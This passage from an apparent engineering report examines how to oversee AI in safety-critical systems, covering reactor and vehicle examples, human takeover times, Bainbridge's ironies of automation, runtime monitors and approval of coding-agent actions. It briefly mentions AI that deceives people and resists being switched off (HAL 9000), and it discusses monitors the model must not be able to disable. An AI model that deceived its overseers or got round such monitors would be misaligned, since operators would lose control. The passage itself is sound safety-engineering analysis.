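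The requirements increase less evenly. The standard's target for dangerous random hardware failures is below one in 10 million hours for both B and C, and below one in 100 million hours for D. The standard also requires stricter design and testing methods for the higher letters. These methods matter more than the hardware targets for a trained component, because most of its errors are systematic, but many of the methods assume a written specification that it doesn't have.

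The table raises the requirement when nobody can correct the machine's errors, but does not lower it for the errors a driver no longer makes. A car without a driver can therefore need a D and still crash less often than a car with one. An SAE level does not translate directly into a controllability grade. Two cars at level 2 may have different grades, because the grade depends on how strongly the system can steer and how closely the driver is paying attention.

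Other schemes use the level itself. EASA, as quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, proposes to classify AI by its authority, with the safety impact of a failure as an additional criterion. Two systems with equally serious failures may therefore need different evidence. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for their own use, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, with more rigorous controls at each step up. That is a reasonable default, but Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money by itself and one that needs only a simple approval to do so carry similar risks despite their different levels.

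### How close the AI is to the safety function

None of these scales shows whether engineers have adequate methods for checking the AI in the first place. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, brings that in. Its grid has two sides. One describes how directly the AI affects a safety function, which for the reactor could mean any of the following:

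| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, making automatic decisions | A trained model decides when to trip the feed |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without making those decisions | A model diagnoses faults in the trip's sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A model helps to write the trip's software |
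| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model chooses the reactor's temperature |
| D | Outside, with barriers that prevent any effect | A model drafts letters to customers |

The other side has three classes of AI technology. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. A simple formula with a few learned coefficients might qualify, since an engineer can check it over its whole range. For class II, existing standards are not enough on their own, but engineers can identify additional methods to fill the gaps. For class III, nobody has identified an adequate set of methods.

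An engineer reads the two sides together. A class I model could decide when to trip the feed if it met the ordinary standard for a trip, but a class III model in that role would have no accepted route to approval, however well it performed in tests. The owner could move the class III model out of the safety function and put a conventional trip between it and the vessel, an arrangement the report also covers.

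Deciding on the class is the hard part. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, finds that AI techniques are very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend, and that other safety arguments will be needed to compensate. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether the methods available for a large neural network are sufficient, and so whether it belongs in class II or class III.

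TR 5469 contains no requirements that a manufacturer could be held to. ISO and IEC are turning it into a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. They registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was a committee draft by spring 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April. According to a published proposal for the series, the scope is unchanged from the original report, so the new documents should cover the same topics in a more binding form.

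### One reactor temperature, three levels

Suppose an AI chooses the target temperature for each batch in the reactor. The reactor runs about 1,000 batches a year, and one target in 1,000 is high enough to start a runaway reaction. The conventional trip remains in place and fails one time in 100. These figures and the ones that follow are invented.

In the first arrangement, the AI only recommends a target temperature. The operator works out a target from the recipe, compares it with the recommendation and types in a number. The operator lets through one dangerous target in ten. In the second, the AI's target appears beside an "approve" button. The operator no longer does the calculation and lets through half of the dangerous targets. In the third, the AI sets the temperature alone, and every dangerous target reaches the vessel.

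| Arrangement | EASA level | Dangerous targets reaching the vessel | Alarm goes unanswered | Trip fails | Vessel overheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends | 1B | 0.1 a year | 1 | 0.01 | Once in 1,000 years |
| AI sets with approval | 2A | 0.5 a year | 1 | 0.01 | Once in 200 years |
| AI sets alone, operator answers alarms | 3A | 1 a year | 0.1 | 0.01 | Once in 1,000 years |
| AI sets alone, nobody on duty | 3B | 1 a year | 1 | 0.01 | Once in 100 years |

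In the alarm column, the fuel-storage rule allows no credit for the first two rows, because an operator who has just typed in or approved a target may mistake a real alarm for a false one. An operator who had no part in choosing the target can look at the alarm afresh, so the third row keeps the usual figure of 0.1.

On these figures, asking for approval is five times worse than letting the AI act alone while an operator answers alarms. This assumes the operator stays as alert as before. If the operator left half of the alarms unanswered after months with nothing to do, the vessel would overheat once in 200 years in the third row too.

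More automation can also mean more decisions. An AI working alone might reset the temperature every hour, which is 24 times a day instead of about three. If each decision had the same independent chance of error, there would be eight times as many dangerous targets, and the frequency in the third row would rise to once in 125 years. Consecutive decisions about the same batch are not fully independent, so the true increase would probably be smaller.

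The severity is the same in every row, because a burst vessel does the same damage whoever chose the temperature. The rows differ in how often the trip is needed. If the owner will accept one overheated vessel in 1,000 years from this cause, the trip may fail one time in 100 when the AI recommends, one time in 500 when it needs approval, and one time in 1,000 when nobody is on duty. By the 3/n rule, supporting those figures would take about 300, 1,500 and 3,000 trials without a failure.

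Other scales describe the approval arrangement differently. It would be level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the middle of their range. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it could be level 1 if the operator plans the work and must approve every target, but level 4 if the AI plans the work and asks only about unusual targets. An owner who reports "human approval" to an insurer or a regulator should therefore also state which targets need approval, what the operator sees before approving them, and how many bad targets operators caught in trials.

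All four arrangements would probably be at usage level C in TR 5469, because the AI stays outside the trip but can make it necessary more often. If the owner let the same AI also decide when to trip the feed, the usage level would become A1, and the trip's figure of 0.01 would no longer be safe to use. A single mistake about the reaction could lead the AI both to choose a dangerous temperature and to leave the feed running. With nobody on duty, the vessel could then overheat as often as the AI chose a dangerous target, once a year.

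## Why people often cannot take control in time

When an AI sets the reactor's temperature on its own, an operator who responds to alarms cuts the expected number of overheated vessels by a factor of ten. This reduction depends on the operator noticing the alarm, understanding it and acting before the reaction runs away.

People usually lose control of a machine because it is too fast for them, they cannot see what it is doing, or they have stopped watching. A clearer display or a slower machine helps with these problems. People could also lose control of a machine that works against correction, such as HAL 9000, the film computer that deceives its crew and is very hard to switch off. The same remedies might do nothing against a system that hides its faults. The evidence from aviation, driving and process plants covers only the first three causes, not machines with aims of their own.

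### Four conditions for stepping in

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, list four things that determine whether an operator is likely to intervene in time. They try the list on a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner:

| Condition | What the assessor asks | Scale | Roomba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time delay | How soon does the AI's output take effect? | Seconds, minutes, hours or days | Seconds |
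| Observability | How much of its relevant workings can a person see? | 0 (black box) to 5 | 3 |
| Human attention | How often does anyone check when nothing seems wrong? | Hours a day, or time between checks | Weeks between checks |
| Correctability | How easily can a person put the problem right? | 0 to 5 | 5 |

The owner hardly ever watches the cleaning robot, but can reset it or clean the floor by hand, so a failure does little harm. Williams and Yampolskiy put the worst damage at a few hundred dollars, but a footnote in their paper describes a similar robot that tangled itself in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. A correctability of 5 is right for a dirty floor but not for that accident, so an assessor should rate each possible harm separately.

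A good score on one condition cannot make up for a bad score on another. An attentive operator with a perfect display cannot prevent harm that occurs in a tenth of a second. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore recommend a monitoring device or procedure when the delay is very short and people cannot see or do not watch the system. They also recommend a backup that does not use AI if people cannot easily correct the system or take it offline.

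More information does not always make a system easier to observe. Williams and Yampolskiy mention two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island that contradicted each other and confused the operators. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes a Boeing 737-800 that crashed on its approach to Amsterdam in 2009. The crew knew that one of the plane's two radar altimeters had failed, but did not realise that the automatic throttle was using the bad readings and had reduced the thrust too far. The cockpit showed the same label for two different throttle behaviours, and the crew would have expected the harmless one.

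### One and a half seconds

Suppose the factory's guided vehicle is travelling at 2 metres per second when a person steps out 3 metres ahead, and the vehicle fails to detect them. A remote operator is already watching the right camera, with a finger on the stop button. She needs 1.5 seconds to notice the person, realise that the vehicle is not slowing, and press the button.

The vehicle covers 3 metres in that time, so it reaches the person just as she presses. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. The brakes would therefore have to come on after 2 metres, one second after the person appeared and half a second before she presses.

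| Arrangement | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Person 3 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, 2 metres per second | 3.0 m | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | Hit |
| Same, with video half a second late | 4.0 m | 1.0 m | 5.0 m | Hit |
| Operator, 1.5 metres per second | 2.25 m | 0.56 m | 2.81 m | Vehicle stops just short |
| Automatic scanner that reacts in 0.1 seconds | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | 1.2 m | Vehicle stops well short |

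Slowing the vehicle by a quarter gives the operator just enough time, which urging her to be careful would not do. But she must still be looking at this vehicle. If she supervises six vehicles and looks at each screen for two seconds in turn, she may not see this one for ten seconds, during which it travels 20 metres.

### How long drivers take

A person who is doing something else needs longer than 1.5 seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found an average time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and faster if the situation was urgent.

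Some drivers take much longer than average to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds, during which a car at that speed would travel about 800 metres. The drivers had no reason to hurry, so these times do not measure how quickly they could have reacted to danger, but they do show that a design based on the average driver would give many drivers too little time.

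Studies of this kind usually time the driver's first action, such as touching the brake. A driver can do that before working out what is on the road.

Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, report the view of 30 specialists that operators often have too little time to react when an autonomous system hands over control. The fatal crash in Tempe is one of their examples. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping addresses this by requiring the car to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. Ten seconds would be enough for most, but not all, of the drivers in the simulator.

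It is less clear how much attention drivers lose when the car only helps with the driving. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found that drivers' mental workload moved away from its best level, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### Bainbridge's argument

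Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people find it hard to supervise a machine and then take over from it. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Its argument has five steps.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever remains, which tends to include the hardest work, such as diagnosing a fault and bringing the process back under control.

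Taking control takes skill, and skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often.

The operator also needs a current picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has to act without that preparation.

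Monitoring an automated system does not keep operators' understanding of its state up to date. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Asking operators to write down the readings may not help, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

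Finally, operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Bainbridge concludes that automation gives operators a task that only someone already controlling the plant can do.

An operator cannot check each of a computer's decisions in real time if the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account. And if the owner bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why the operator's judgement should override the computer's.

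The step about practice is the easiest for an owner to address. Operators can train on simulators or run the plant by hand for part of each shift. Frequent alarms also keep people in practice. A system that almost never needs intervention provides no such practice, so Bainbridge thought the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training.

### Testing the argument

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their meta-analysis, which looked for this pattern in 18 experiments. They call the pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

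Researchers ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from least to most automated, then correlated that order with how well people performed. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always got worse. While the automation worked, the average correlation was +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34 across nine experiments, five of which showed the expected decline.

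The decline was steepest when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlation there was −0.90, although very few experiments made that comparison. People who still choose the action themselves seem to understand the situation better. That would favour having the reactor's operator work out a temperature before looking at the AI's recommendation.

The correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size, because they use only ranks. Most participants were students, who may not behave like experienced professionals.

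Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested how different amounts of automation affected licensed crews following realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. More automation did not reduce the crews' workload or make them worse at dealing with failures, and it improved their awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that complex plants differ in kind from simple systems, so laboratory results may not carry over to them.

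Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed, while the computer support kept working and helped the crew deal with it. They also object that each condition had only eight crews, and that the awareness measure tested whether crews knew which readings were important, not what those readings were. The crews' own ratings suggested they felt more out of touch as automation increased.

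The objection about the valve is decisive for Bainbridge's argument, which is about what happens after the automation fails. The simulator study shows that good support can help professionals through a plant fault, but not how they would manage without it. Wickens and colleagues accept that this question remains open for real control rooms.

### Doctors who got used to help

Loss of skill is hard to measure in a plant because serious faults are rare. It is easier to measure in doctors who perform colonoscopies, because they look for growths in the bowel many times a week and researchers can count how often the doctors find one.

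Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths on the screen. The doctors used the AI for some examinations and not for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after it was introduced. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma |
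|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

Loss of skill is a possible explanation, but the study was not a randomised trial. Even with AI (third row), the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. If the AI was helping at all, something else may have changed, such as which patients came for an examination. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors might instead have been paying less attention when the AI was off, which would matter just as much to a patient but would need a different remedy.

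### What Boeing expected of its pilots

The software at fault in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes followed fixed rules and was not AI. But Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to correct that software, and investigators could later compare the assessment's assumptions with what real crews did.

The software, called MCAS, moved part of the tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed that the nose was too high. It used only one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could make it push the nose down in normal flight. Boeing rated this event "major", the middle of five grades, in its functional hazard assessment. It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, counter it with the controls and, if necessary, cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing allowed them about four seconds to react.

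Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 189 people on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The NTSB reported that Boeing had tested its assumption about how pilots would respond by making the tail move in a simulator, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to find the cause among several alarms, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A US House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

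These pilots were attentive, but the other three of Williams and Yampolskiy's conditions hampered them. They could not easily see what was happening, because the Lion Air crew's manuals did not describe MCAS and the alarms pointed to other problems. They had little time, because the software pushed the nose down again a few seconds after each correction. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the motor, but the aircraft was going so fast that they could not turn the tail's hand wheel against the force of the air.

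The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the motor and flew on to their destination. This showed that a crew could respond as Boeing expected, but the safety assessment needed evidence that almost every crew would. Getting that evidence would have required testing ordinary crews with all the alarms sounding.

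### When a process plant counts on its operator

Process engineers require an operator's response to fit within a measured period. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, accepts the usual estimate of a 0.1 probability that an operator will fail to carry out a simple, well-documented action, if the signal is clear and the operator has at least ten minutes to respond.

Suppose the reactor's high-temperature alarm sounds 15 minutes before the reaction becomes unstoppable. With assumed figures, the response looks like this:

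| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 minute |
| Work out that the cooling pump has failed | 5 minutes |
| Reach the standby pump and start it | 3 minutes |
| Wait for the cooling to take effect | 4 minutes |
| **Total** | **13 minutes** |

The operator has two minutes to spare. If an AI controls the cooling valve, it could use up those two minutes without anybody noticing. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it. As the pump weakens, the AI opens the valve wider and the temperature stays normal. Once the valve is fully open, the AI can't compensate any further and the temperature climbs quickly. If the alarm leaves only six minutes, the operator cannot finish in time. The probability that the operator fails rises from 0.1 to 1, and the reactor overheats once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000. An alarm on the valve's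 position would restore some of the lost time.

Handing over control can itself cause an accident. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) used STPA to look for unsafe transfers of control between an operator and an AI in a nuclear plant. A transfer can come too late or remain incomplete. The operator may take control without knowing the state of the plant, or hand control back during a phase that the AI cannot manage. The paper cites an incident at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, when the transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual control was not completed and the reactor's power rose too far within about 40 seconds.

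### Estimating human error

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will make a mistake or fail to recover from one. Feary and Roth point out that it should cover both mistakes and recovery, since people can also stop an accident or make it less severe.

SPAR-H, a method that engineers developed for American nuclear plants, starts with a basic failure probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem. The analyst multiplies this by factors for the conditions. Barely enough time multiplies it by 10, high stress by 2 and low experience by 10. An operator who faces all three would have a failure probability of 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 2, which is impossible. When several conditions are bad, SPAR-H therefore uses a formula that keeps the result below 1. With M as the product of the factors, here 200:

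0.01M ÷ (0.01(M − 1) + 1) = 2 ÷ 2.99 = 0.67

The operator would fail about two times in three. In better conditions the same person, with the same display, would fail once in 100.

Automation can affect each of these factors. Fast automation leaves less time, a sudden handover adds stress, and long periods of watching reduce practice. An analyst who keeps the basic 0.01 after the owner installs an AI assumes that the AI has changed none of them.

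The numbers are based on limited evidence. The NRC has collected data from experiments with licensed operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, records of crews' training sessions, and laboratory studies of novices, and says each source has strengths and weaknesses. Crews in training expect something to go wrong, unlike a crew on a quiet night shift. Feary and Roth add that optimism can bias estimates of how well people will perform. For an AI adviser, the analyst must also estimate how likely an operator is to follow wrong advice, which nobody has had to measure at plants without such an adviser.

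### Approving what a software agent does

Unlike the guided vehicle's operator, the user of a software agent can have enough time to decide, because an agent that asks for permission before it runs a command will wait for an answer. Human control is then most likely to fail because the user isn't paying enough attention.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone does not show whether users read the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A user who reads them might refuse all ten and another 60 that are merely unnecessary, while a user who does not might refuse 70 at random. Both approve 93 per cent, but the second user lets through about nine of the ten harmful requests.

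Other figures from the company show that some users stop approving each action individually. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to move from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

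This change has advantages, because a person who reads hundreds of harmless requests will probably stop reading them properly, and an interruption at least shows that somebody was watching. But it puts the user in the position Bainbridge described, watching a system that usually works. Time is also limited again, because an agent can delete a folder in a fraction of a second and an interruption can only stop what it does next. The harm depends on correctability, since a user may lose the work without a recent backup but loses only a few minutes with one.

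Anthropic's figures describe how people use one company's product but do not measure how many harmful actions those people catch. An employer could measure that by occasionally inserting a request that is clearly wrong but safe to approve, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images their staff inspect. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it, so the employer should tell users that some requests are tests.

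### When people do prevent accidents

Accident reports make human intervention look less effective than it is. Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan (2025), in *Risk Perception in Complex Systems*, examined 30 accidents at process plants and 30 involving automated vehicles, using a language model to extract the details and checking its output by hand. Human intervention fully succeeded in only two of the plant cases and four of the vehicle cases. But the sample excludes most successes, because there is no accident to investigate when an operator prevents one. The plants also used conventional automation without AI.

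Qantas Flight 32 shows that people can manage a complex failure in better conditions. In November 2010 an engine on the Airbus A380 broke apart shortly after take-off from Singapore, damaging the wing and many of the aircraft's systems. The crew faced dozens of warnings, but the aircraft could still fly on its other engines. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, and they circled for about 50 minutes while they worked through the messages and established what still worked. They then landed, and all 469 people on board survived. The 737 MAX crews also faced confusing alarms, but they had less time to work through them.

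People can also do things that nobody planned. When the Fukushima nuclear plant lost power in 2011, the written procedures no longer applied. Feary and Roth describe how operators powered instruments with car batteries to find out what state the plant was in. The operators could not prevent the meltdowns, but no automatic system on the site was designed to improvise in that way. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the related argument that variation in how people work is indispensable, and that few of the usual remedies for human error would succeed without it.

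People who can intervene also sometimes overrule a machine that is right. In 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's mistaken instruction instead of a different one from an automatic collision-avoidance system. Feary and Roth report that ten years later some crews still put a controller's instructions ahead of the automatic system's, and that in some situations they were right to do so.

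Bainbridge advised dividing the work according to the time available. If a failure can do its damage within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. If operators can safely take several minutes to work out what is happening, they can shut the process down themselves. Between these extremes, operators may be able to gain time with a response they have practised until they no longer have to think about it.

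This division works best if the machine has a safe state it can hold while a person thinks. Stopping is often suitable, but not always. Thieme and colleagues describe how more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street in 2022 and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees moved them. A few months later, a single robotaxi stopped on tram tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. Nobody was hurt, but a car that stops in front of an ambulance could do serious harm. Thieme and colleagues suggest that the stranded robotaxis would have caused less disruption if they had first driven to a parking space.

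In the factory, the owner could rely on the guided vehicle's automatic scanner to detect and respond to the person 3 metres ahead. The remote operator could handle cases where the vehicle has already stopped, such as when a fallen pallet blocks an aisle. She would have all the time she needed to look around through the cameras and would get regular practice at driving the vehicle by hand.

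## Building a safety argument around an AI component

The factory can rely on an automatic scanner to stop the guided vehicle and leave slower problems to a remote operator, but the owner still has to convince an assessor that this is safe. An assessor of ordinary software would start by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody can do that with a trained model, so engineers have tried restricting the AI with simpler devices, examining its training, and setting out an argument about the whole system that critics can challenge.

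### From requirement to code to test

Suppose the reactor's conventional trip must shut the feed valve within one second of the temperature passing 120°C. An engineer can point to the lines of code that read the thermometer, compare the reading with 120 and send the command. A reviewer can check those lines against the requirement, and a tester can feed in readings of 119.9 and 120.1. The program makes the same comparison at every temperature, so a few tests near the limit are good evidence of how it behaves at other temperatures.

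Engineers also check that every line of code traces back to a requirement, because a line that serves none may do something nobody wanted. To find such lines, they measure structural coverage, the share of the program that the tests have exercised. If no test reaches a line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this method fails for neural networks. People cannot interpret individual weights, so they cannot link a weight to a requirement. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage, and coverage no longer reveals gaps in the testing. The network's behaviour may also change slightly when engineers move it from the powerful computers used for training to a small one on an aircraft.

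Testing a network also reveals less about how it will handle inputs that fall between the tested ones. The National Academies committee points out that safety depends on a kind of smoothness, where an input between two training examples gets an answer between theirs. Adelard warns that trained models often lack this smoothness, so correct answers to two similar pictures do not guarantee a correct answer to a third between them. Repairs are also harder to check, because retraining affects the whole network, whereas a programmer can change a trip's threshold from 120 to 118 without changing the rest of its code.

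### A simple program that can overrule the AI

Suppose the owner lets a trained model move the cooling valve because the model wastes less energy than the operators do. The owner can add a runtime monitor, a simpler and separately assured program that overrides the model when the temperature gets too high. The monitor reads its own thermometer once a second. When it intervenes, it disconnects the model and fully opens a second cooling valve, which the model cannot move. The trip at 120°C remains as a last resort.

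The monitor must act early enough for the second valve to work. In this invented example, the temperature can rise by at most 0.2 degrees a second, and the extra cooling takes 60 seconds to stop the rise, so the temperature could climb another 12 degrees. The thermometer may read 1 degree too low, and the one-second wait between readings adds 0.2 degrees. The monitor must therefore switch at 120 − 13.2 = 106.8°C.

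| Who has control | Condition | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Below 106.8°C, thermometer working | Nothing |
| Model | 106.8°C or above, or no thermometer signal | Disconnects the model and opens the second valve |
| Fallback | Below 95°C for ten minutes, and an operator agrees | Returns control to the model |

The gap between 106.8 and 95 degrees prevents control from passing back and forth every few seconds. The monitor assumes the fastest possible rise even when the temperature is climbing slowly, because the reaction speeds up as it warms and the model could close its own valve at any moment.

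The owner has to prove that:

- the temperature cannot rise faster than 0.2 degrees a second, whatever the model does
- the second valve can stop the rise from every state in which the monitor might open it, including states that human operators would never have created
- the monitor's program is correct, and the model cannot disable it, delay it or change its readings
- the switch does no harm of its own, such as chilling the mixture so much that unreacted liquid builds up

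Engineers can prove all of this with chemistry, code review and conventional tests, without knowing how the model makes its decisions.

The monitor also limits how useful the model can be. If the plant runs most efficiently at 110°C, the monitor will keep interrupting the model before the plant reaches that temperature. The owner could fit a second valve that stops the rise in 30 seconds, which would move the switching point to 112.8°C. Adelard describes a general trade-off in which tighter limits are easier to monitor but reduce the benefits of using AI.

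### When there is no easy check or safe fallback

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitors, which they also call guards, for problems whose answers are hard to produce but easier to check. For example, comparing a temperature with a limit is easier than choosing the best valve setting.

When the language model summarises alarms, an ordinary program can check that every critical alarm appears in the summary and add any that are missing, but it can't check whether the summary explains the alarms correctly.

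A pedestrian detector is even harder to monitor, because a monitor that could always tell whether a picture contained a person would be the detector the owner wanted. The factory's safety scanner avoids this problem by checking only whether anything is close. That works at walking pace in a factory, but a car that braked hard for every plastic bag would cause accidents.

Designers can also monitor a model's inputs or its signs of uncertainty, but Adelard sees difficulties with both. A program may be unable to judge from an image whether the lighting is suitable, although the owner could install extra lamps and a light meter. A model's confidence score comes from the same network that may be making the mistake, and Adelard advises against treating the score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations.

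A novelty detector, which warns that an input is unlike the training data, has a similar weakness. According to the National Academies committee, networks tend to learn only the features that their training task requires, so they may not register a new object that differs in some other way. Developers can test the detector on unfamiliar objects they have collected, but they cannot know before deployment whether those objects resemble those that will appear in use.

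Detecting a problem with the AI is of little use unless the system can then respond safely. An ordinary program is unlikely to be available as a fallback, because if one could do the AI's job, the owner would probably have used it in the first place. Adelard therefore expects that the AI will often have to hand over to a person, who may have too little time to respond or know too little about the situation.

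An agent that carries out long sequences of actions is especially hard to monitor because first steps that look odd might lead to a good result, and harmless-looking ones to a bad result. Adelard concludes that, without a way to judge a planned sequence, a monitor can respond only once the system has entered an unsafe state. By then, the agent may already have deleted files or sent a message.

### AI control of a distillation column

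A chemical plant in Japan has let an AI control part of its process while keeping conventional protection. The AI adjusts valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Experienced operators had set these valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not do it. Yokogawa (2022), which developed the AI with a Japanese university, reports that the AI ran the column for 35 days in early 2022.

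Engineers first trained the AI on a simulator built from the plant's design data. They then compared its decisions with past records and live readings, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the plant's control system only after these checks. They kept the existing interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) and emergency shutdown equipment, and planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

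Yokogawa (2023) reports that the plant's owner formally adopted the AI after almost a year of trials. The AI had kept working as the outside temperature varied by about 40 degrees, and it had used 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

These are the companies' own figures, and they don't include how often the safety equipment had to intervene. Even if the AI had made no dangerous mistake in the first 35 days, or 840 hours, the 3/n rule would support only a dangerous-mistake rate below one in 280 hours. A full year without one would support a rate below about one in 2,900 hours. The trial is good evidence that the AI can run the column, but the case for its safety depends mainly on the shutdown equipment.

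The companies also consider it a strength that they kept the same model after modifying the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Under the rules that chemical companies adopted after Flixborough, the owner would need to review the modifications before restarting the plant and could not rely on good performance afterwards.

### Checking a rover's route before it moves

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes on Mars that an AI had planned. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reports drives of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. The AI used pictures from orbit and slope data to identify boulders, sand ripples and other hazards, then drew a path around them.

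If the Mars rover had headed for a boulder during NASA's first AI-planned drive, nobody on Earth could have stopped it in time. A signal takes about twenty minutes each way, according to *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, published by Anthropic, which developed the AI. A controller would see the danger twenty minutes late, and the command to stop would take another twenty minutes to arrive. At an assumed speed of 100 metres an hour, the rover would travel about 67 metres in those forty minutes.

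Before sending the commands, the engineers therefore ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables. This is safer than watching for trouble during the drive, because engineers who find a bad plan beforehand lose only the time it takes to make another.

If many plans are dangerous, the check has to catch nearly all of them. Suppose one plan in five is dangerous and the check misses one dangerous plan in 100. Of 1,000 plans, it would approve the 800 safe ones and two dangerous ones, so about one approved plan in 400 would be dangerous. The twin can also miss hazards that its designers left out, such as sand that is softer than it looks from orbit.

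EASA takes a similar view of AI tools in aviation companies. A tool may not need formal approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety work without checking it, the company should have the tool approved to a standard that matches the risk.

### Assuring the training

Sometimes the owner has no good check on the model's output and must find out how far to trust the model itself. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for planned steps to find and correct errors in the training process, in order to show that the finished model performs as required, handles new inputs and tolerates small disturbances.

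EASA has developed the method for aviation, but the guided vehicle's detector can serve as an example. The developers would:

1. State where the detector will work and how often it may miss a person there.
2. Collect data that cover those conditions, check the labels, and keep the training and test data separate.
3. Train the network, recording the data and settings so that somebody else could trace how they produced it.
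4. Test it on new data, including poor images, and estimate how much worse it might perform in service.
5. Convert it for the vehicle's computer and check that its behaviour has not changed.

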